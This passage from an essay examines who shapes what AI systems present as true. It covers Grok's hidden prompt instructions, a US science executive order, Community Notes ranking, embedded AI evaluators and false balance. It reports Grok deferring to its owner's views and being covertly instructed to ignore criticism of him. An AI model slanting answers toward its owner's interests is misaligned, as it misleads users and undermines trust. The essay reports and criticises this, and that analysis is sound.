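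The prompt Willison obtained in July 2025 didn't mention Musk, and it instructed Grok to search for sources representing all sides. Hidden instructions had seemed the obvious explanation for Grok's behaviour because of two earlier incidents. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee for it. In May, Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing its prompts.

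Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended, and that Grok had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that it should consult his views. xAI gave a similar explanation and added an instruction to base answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI called the behaviour wrong for a truth-seeking AI and promised to fix the model itself.

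The explanation is plausible, since a small change of wording changed the behaviour. But outsiders couldn't rule out that training had favoured Musk's views, because only xAI had the training records. At launch, xAI hadn't published a system card, the technical account that usually accompanies a new model, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

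Grok had picked up an internet joke and given its surname as "MechaHitler". To fix this, xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, as Willison noted. That would stop Grok from repeating the joke, but it could also keep it from using accurate reporting about its own faults.

### The "Gold Standard Science" order

Governments can also influence what a system treats as true through official science, which language models and the people who grade them often accept as authoritative. In May 2025, Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an order on how federal agencies produce and use science. It lists nine criteria, including that science must be reproducible, "communicative of error and uncertainty", "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses", subject to unbiased peer review and free from conflicts of interest.

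Much of the order would improve almost any agency's work. It requires staff to document how uncertainty passes through their models and how likely the models' assumptions are. Agencies must publish the data and computer code behind influential findings, with exceptions for privacy, security and similar matters. Their policies should protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views.

The order also gives serious examples of past failures. The federal fisheries service based a ruling on a worst-case projection for right whales that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned the ruling. Agencies also used a climate scenario in which the world would burn more coal than is thought recoverable. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to stop officials from misusing science for political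 ends. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order as a direct response to the many published findings that other researchers can't reproduce.

Critics object mainly to how agencies will enforce it. Each agency head chooses a "senior appointee", either a presidential appointee or a non-career senior official, to run the process for judging alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer staff for discipline. Unless another law requires otherwise, agencies may deal with violations only through this process. The appointee may consult scientists when setting it up, but doesn't have to.

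The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* points out that this puts political appointees in charge of overseeing research, and that the order revokes policies meant to reduce political interference. *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, calls the order a smoke screen for a political agenda. *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, disputes the order's premise that trust in scientists is collapsing. It cites polls in which trust was below its pre-pandemic level but had begun to recover.

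Defenders of the order can reply that someone has to oversee government scientists, who have their own interests and opinions, and that voters can at least remove the politicians who appoint the overseers. The order also excludes honest error and differences of opinion from its definition of misconduct.

That reply would be stronger if the order set clear tests. Suppose a government scientist estimates that a pollutant raises deaths by between 1% and 6%. The order rightly requires reporting the whole range. But it says that agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. It gives no figure for "highly unlikely", and deciding how much precaution is too much is a value judgement. An appointee who wants weaker pollution limits has a conflict of interest by the order's own standards, and could object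 to the 6% after seeing it.

The budget director can waive any of the order's requirements, and the only actions it requires agencies to review are those taken between January 2021 and January 2025, when Joe Biden was president. Agencies also don't have to publish the risk models they use to choose targets for enforcement, which are the models a person wrongly flagged for investigation would most want to examine.

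### How demands for evidence can delay action

American environmental regulation shows what can happen when people demand more evidence without saying how much would be enough. From the 1920s, Robert Kehoe, a scientist who advised the makers of leaded petrol, argued that companies should be free to sell it until someone proved it harmed the public. The industry paid for much of the research over the next four decades.

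When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973, the Ethyl Corporation sued, arguing that the agency hadn't proved actual harm. Three appeals judges threw out the rule, but in 1976 the full court restored it and held that a significant risk was enough. Some of the best evidence for the rule came from putting it into effect. Between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by 37%.

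Suppose a ban on an additive would cost $1 billion a year, and the additive does $5 billion of harm a year if it is toxic. The ban is worthwhile once the chance of toxicity passes 20%. If an agency must be 95% sure the additive is toxic before banning it, then at a 60% chance it accepts an expected $3 billion of harm a year to save $1 billion.

A demand for data can also be reasonable. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that adults in the most polluted of six American cities died at a 26% higher rate than those in the cleanest, after adjustment for smoking and other factors. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. They instead gave the data to an independent team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly. In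 2000 the team confirmed the main findings.

In 2018 the EPA nevertheless proposed relying on such studies only if their data were publicly available, though its politically appointed head could grant exceptions. The agency finalized a softer version in January 2021, and a federal court struck it down within weeks. The independent reanalysis was a real test because it could have contradicted the Harvard researchers' findings, whereas the 2018 proposal could have excluded their study without showing that anything in it was wrong.

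### Prompts, provenance and rival systems

The simplest defence against hidden control is to publish a system's instructions. This would have exposed Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk, but not a preference the model acquired in training. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the published instructions are the ones in use.

Provenance records show where information came from. Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents carry cryptographically secure credentials naming their owner, version and main training data, and that each exchange between agents leave a log that nobody can alter. If a chatbot told a pregnant woman that a drug was safe, such records would let her see that the claim came from a ministry's page and not from a clinical trial. They would prove who made the claim but not that it was true, because a ministry can sign a false statement. Marchal and colleagues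 also warn that the records could help governments monitor people.

Another proposal is to create "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked knowledge kept by libraries, universities and similar bodies. These would make it harder to delete an event from the record. Their curators would have considerable power over what counts as true, but that power would be less dangerous if several institutions in different countries kept copies.

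Another defence is to consult several systems. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the models can share a mistake, for instance by relying on the same faulty article. Marchal and colleagues call this danger an epistemic monoculture, and add that AI agents could create a false consensus by posting material that appears to come from many independent sources. Competition between companies doesn't help if they must all satisfy the same censor to sell their products legally.

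### Community Notes

Bridging-based ranking relies on a different kind of independence. It promotes content that people who usually disagree both rate highly. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

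Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm estimates from patterns in the ratings, without data on anyone's politics. In the published version, the fitting penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes ratings to shared viewpoints before helpfulness. In the basic model, X shows a note when i_n reaches about 0.40.

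Suppose μ is 0.2, every user is equally generous (i_u = 0), and each user's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Note A has i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0.05, so the two sides rate it 0.7 and 0.6. Note B has i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.4, so they rate it 0.8 and 0. If 90% of the raters are on the first side, note B would win a simple vote with an average of 0.72 against 0.69, but the algorithm shows only note A.

Published notes seem to be accurate and to have some effect. Allen and colleagues (2024) judged 97.5% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts of a misleading post fell by nearly half once it had a note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only a little more than a tenth, because most sharing happened before the note appeared.

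The main weakness is that more than nine in ten proposed notes never reach the public. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that 74% of the posts showed no note. A correction that one side rejects usually won't appear, however good the evidence.

X also controls the threshold and can change the algorithm, but it publishes the code and ratings, so outsiders can check its results. A similar method could help a developer choose fair wording for answers on abortion or immigration. It would be a poor way to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, which doesn't depend on whether people with different politics agree.

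### Procedural consensus

Because societies disagree about evidence and authority, Marchal and colleagues don't expect everyone to accept the same answers. As a minimum, they propose "procedural consensus", or agreement on how a knowledge system should work. They say the system should be transparent, answerable to society, open to revision, and decentralised rather than belonging to a single entity.

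Members of the public, experts and other groups would help decide how many errors a system can make and still be allowed to work unsupervised in fields such as medicine. Developers would keep a public log of important model updates and retract outputs shown to be false. Communities would have a say in how AI represents their knowledge. Before release, researchers could simulate a social network of AI agents, have someone try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and see whether the others detect the attempt and restore the evidence.

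Under these rules, a public log would have recorded the February change to Grok's instructions, and a ministry could not have made its answer on the pregnancy drug permanent. But the proposal is untested, and it depends on powerful institutions agreeing to limit their own power. China's government would not accept it, and Google, which employs all the paper's authors, would have to give up some control over its own products. The proposal's parts can also conflict. Marchal and colleagues accept that protecting shared knowledge from pollution might require centralised moderation, which would give somebody the kind of power that decentralisation is meant to prevent.

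### Who may publish the results

Outsiders can't correct a system if its owner decides which test results they may see. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance and decides what falls within them.

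The first major report under these terms came out in November. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

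A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and refused to provide the missing material because it could speed up rival developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). The terms vary by evaluator. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce, 2026) that it has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

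OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's public promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

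Funding can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

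These arrangements are much better than relying on a company's word, because somebody outside the company has seen the evidence. Readers also learn that some evidence is missing, whereas sub-postmasters could never learn this about Horizon's error records. But a second evaluator can't repeat the analysis without it. The New Jersey court in the Pickett case dealt with a similar conflict by letting the defence's experts read secret code under a confidentiality order. AI companies could let a rival evaluator or a parliamentary committee read redacted evidence on the same basis.

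### False balance

Letting many people test a claim can make them all seem equally likely to be right. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists increasingly agreed that human activity was contributing. Readers of those articles would have thought the science much less settled than it was.

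Language models can repeat this mistake if their developers define neutrality as equal space for each side. Marchal and colleagues want models to recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it. If a user is curious about the flat-earth theory, a model can explain what the theory's supporters believe without suggesting that they might be right.

It is difficult to decide who should declare a question settled, because an authority can close a question to protect itself, as the Post Office did with Horizon, or reopen one by demanding proof that no study could provide. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that they do. No study can rule out every effect, however small.

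A study can rule out effects above a certain size. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that autism was 7% less common among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The 95% confidence interval ran from 15% less common to 2% more common. If the vaccine had raised the rate of autism by 25%, a study this large would almost certainly have detected it.

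A chatbot that ranked official pages first would have repeated the agency's new wording, and one that gave each side equal space would have presented the question as open. It would be better to answer that, as far as very large studies can tell, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, and to cite the Danish figures as part of the evidence. Anyone could still challenge that answer with a better study, but an official announcement alone would not be a reason to change it.
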